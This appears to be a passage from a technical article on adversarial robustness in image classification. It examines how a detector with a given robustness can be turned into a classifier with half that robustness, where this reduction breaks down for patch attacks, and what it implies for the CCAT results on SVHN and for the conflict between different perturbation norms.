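The construction starts with a detector that is already trained. It shows that a detector needs roughly as much training data as a classifier that is equally robust at half the budget, but it doesn't show whether that data must include attacked images or which attack family they should come from. A detector trained without L2 attacks could therefore resist them without contradicting the proof.

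A claim about unseen attacks is better compared with a classifier that was not trained on those attacks either. This comparison makes CCAT's original L2 result on SVHN look much more suspicious. Its thresholded error of 29.0% at a budget of 2 implies a classifier with up to 71% accuracy at a budget of 1, although CCAT was trained only on L∞ attacks. Stutz and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which was trained on the same L∞ attacks, had 8% accuracy at that L2 budget, even with a confidence threshold. A comparison with one baseline can only raise a suspicion, but this one was justified, as CCAT's possible L2 accuracy on SVHN fell to at most 45.3% in the L∞ re-test.

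### Patches and borders

The proof adds two distances, so it relies on the triangle inequality, which patch size does not satisfy. Suppose changing a 5×5 patch in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image turns x into x̂, and changing another in the bottom right corner turns x̂ into x′. Each patch covers 25 pixels, but a single patch covering both corners would cover all 1,024. A detector that resists patches of 50 pixels therefore gives no guarantee for x′, and the second case of the proof fails.

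A repainted border in a fixed place is easier to handle, because the number of changed border pixels does obey the inequality. If a detector resists an attacker who repaints all 348 border pixels, the construction gives a classifier that resists an attacker who repaints any 174 of them. The check would need a record for that attack, which the usual leaderboards do not include.

### Why the conflict between norms also affects detectors

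Any proof that no classifier can be robust in some situation also rules out a robust detector at twice the perturbation size, because such a detector would yield the classifier that the proof rules out. Tramèr notes that this applies to the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy and to the conflict between robustness under different norms.

The theorem uses one measure of size at a time, so applying it to the conflict between norms needs some care. It applies to an attacker who may use an L∞ change, an L1 change or a mix of the two, such as half of each budget at once. It does not apply if the attacker must choose one or the other, because half of one change followed by half of the other may exceed both budgets.

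In the earlier example with one bright pixel and 10,000 faint ones, no classifier can be more than 50% accurate against an attacker who chooses between an L∞ budget of 0.06 and an L1 budget of 2. By the theorem, no detector can do better than 50% against an attacker who can combine budgets of 0.12 and 4. Half of each budget is enough to shift all the faint pixels and flip the bright one, which makes the picture look exactly like a clean one with the other label. A detector that refused it would have to refuse clean pictures too. The earlier remedy of refusing whenever the bright pixel and the faint ones disagree does not help, because the attacker has made them agree.
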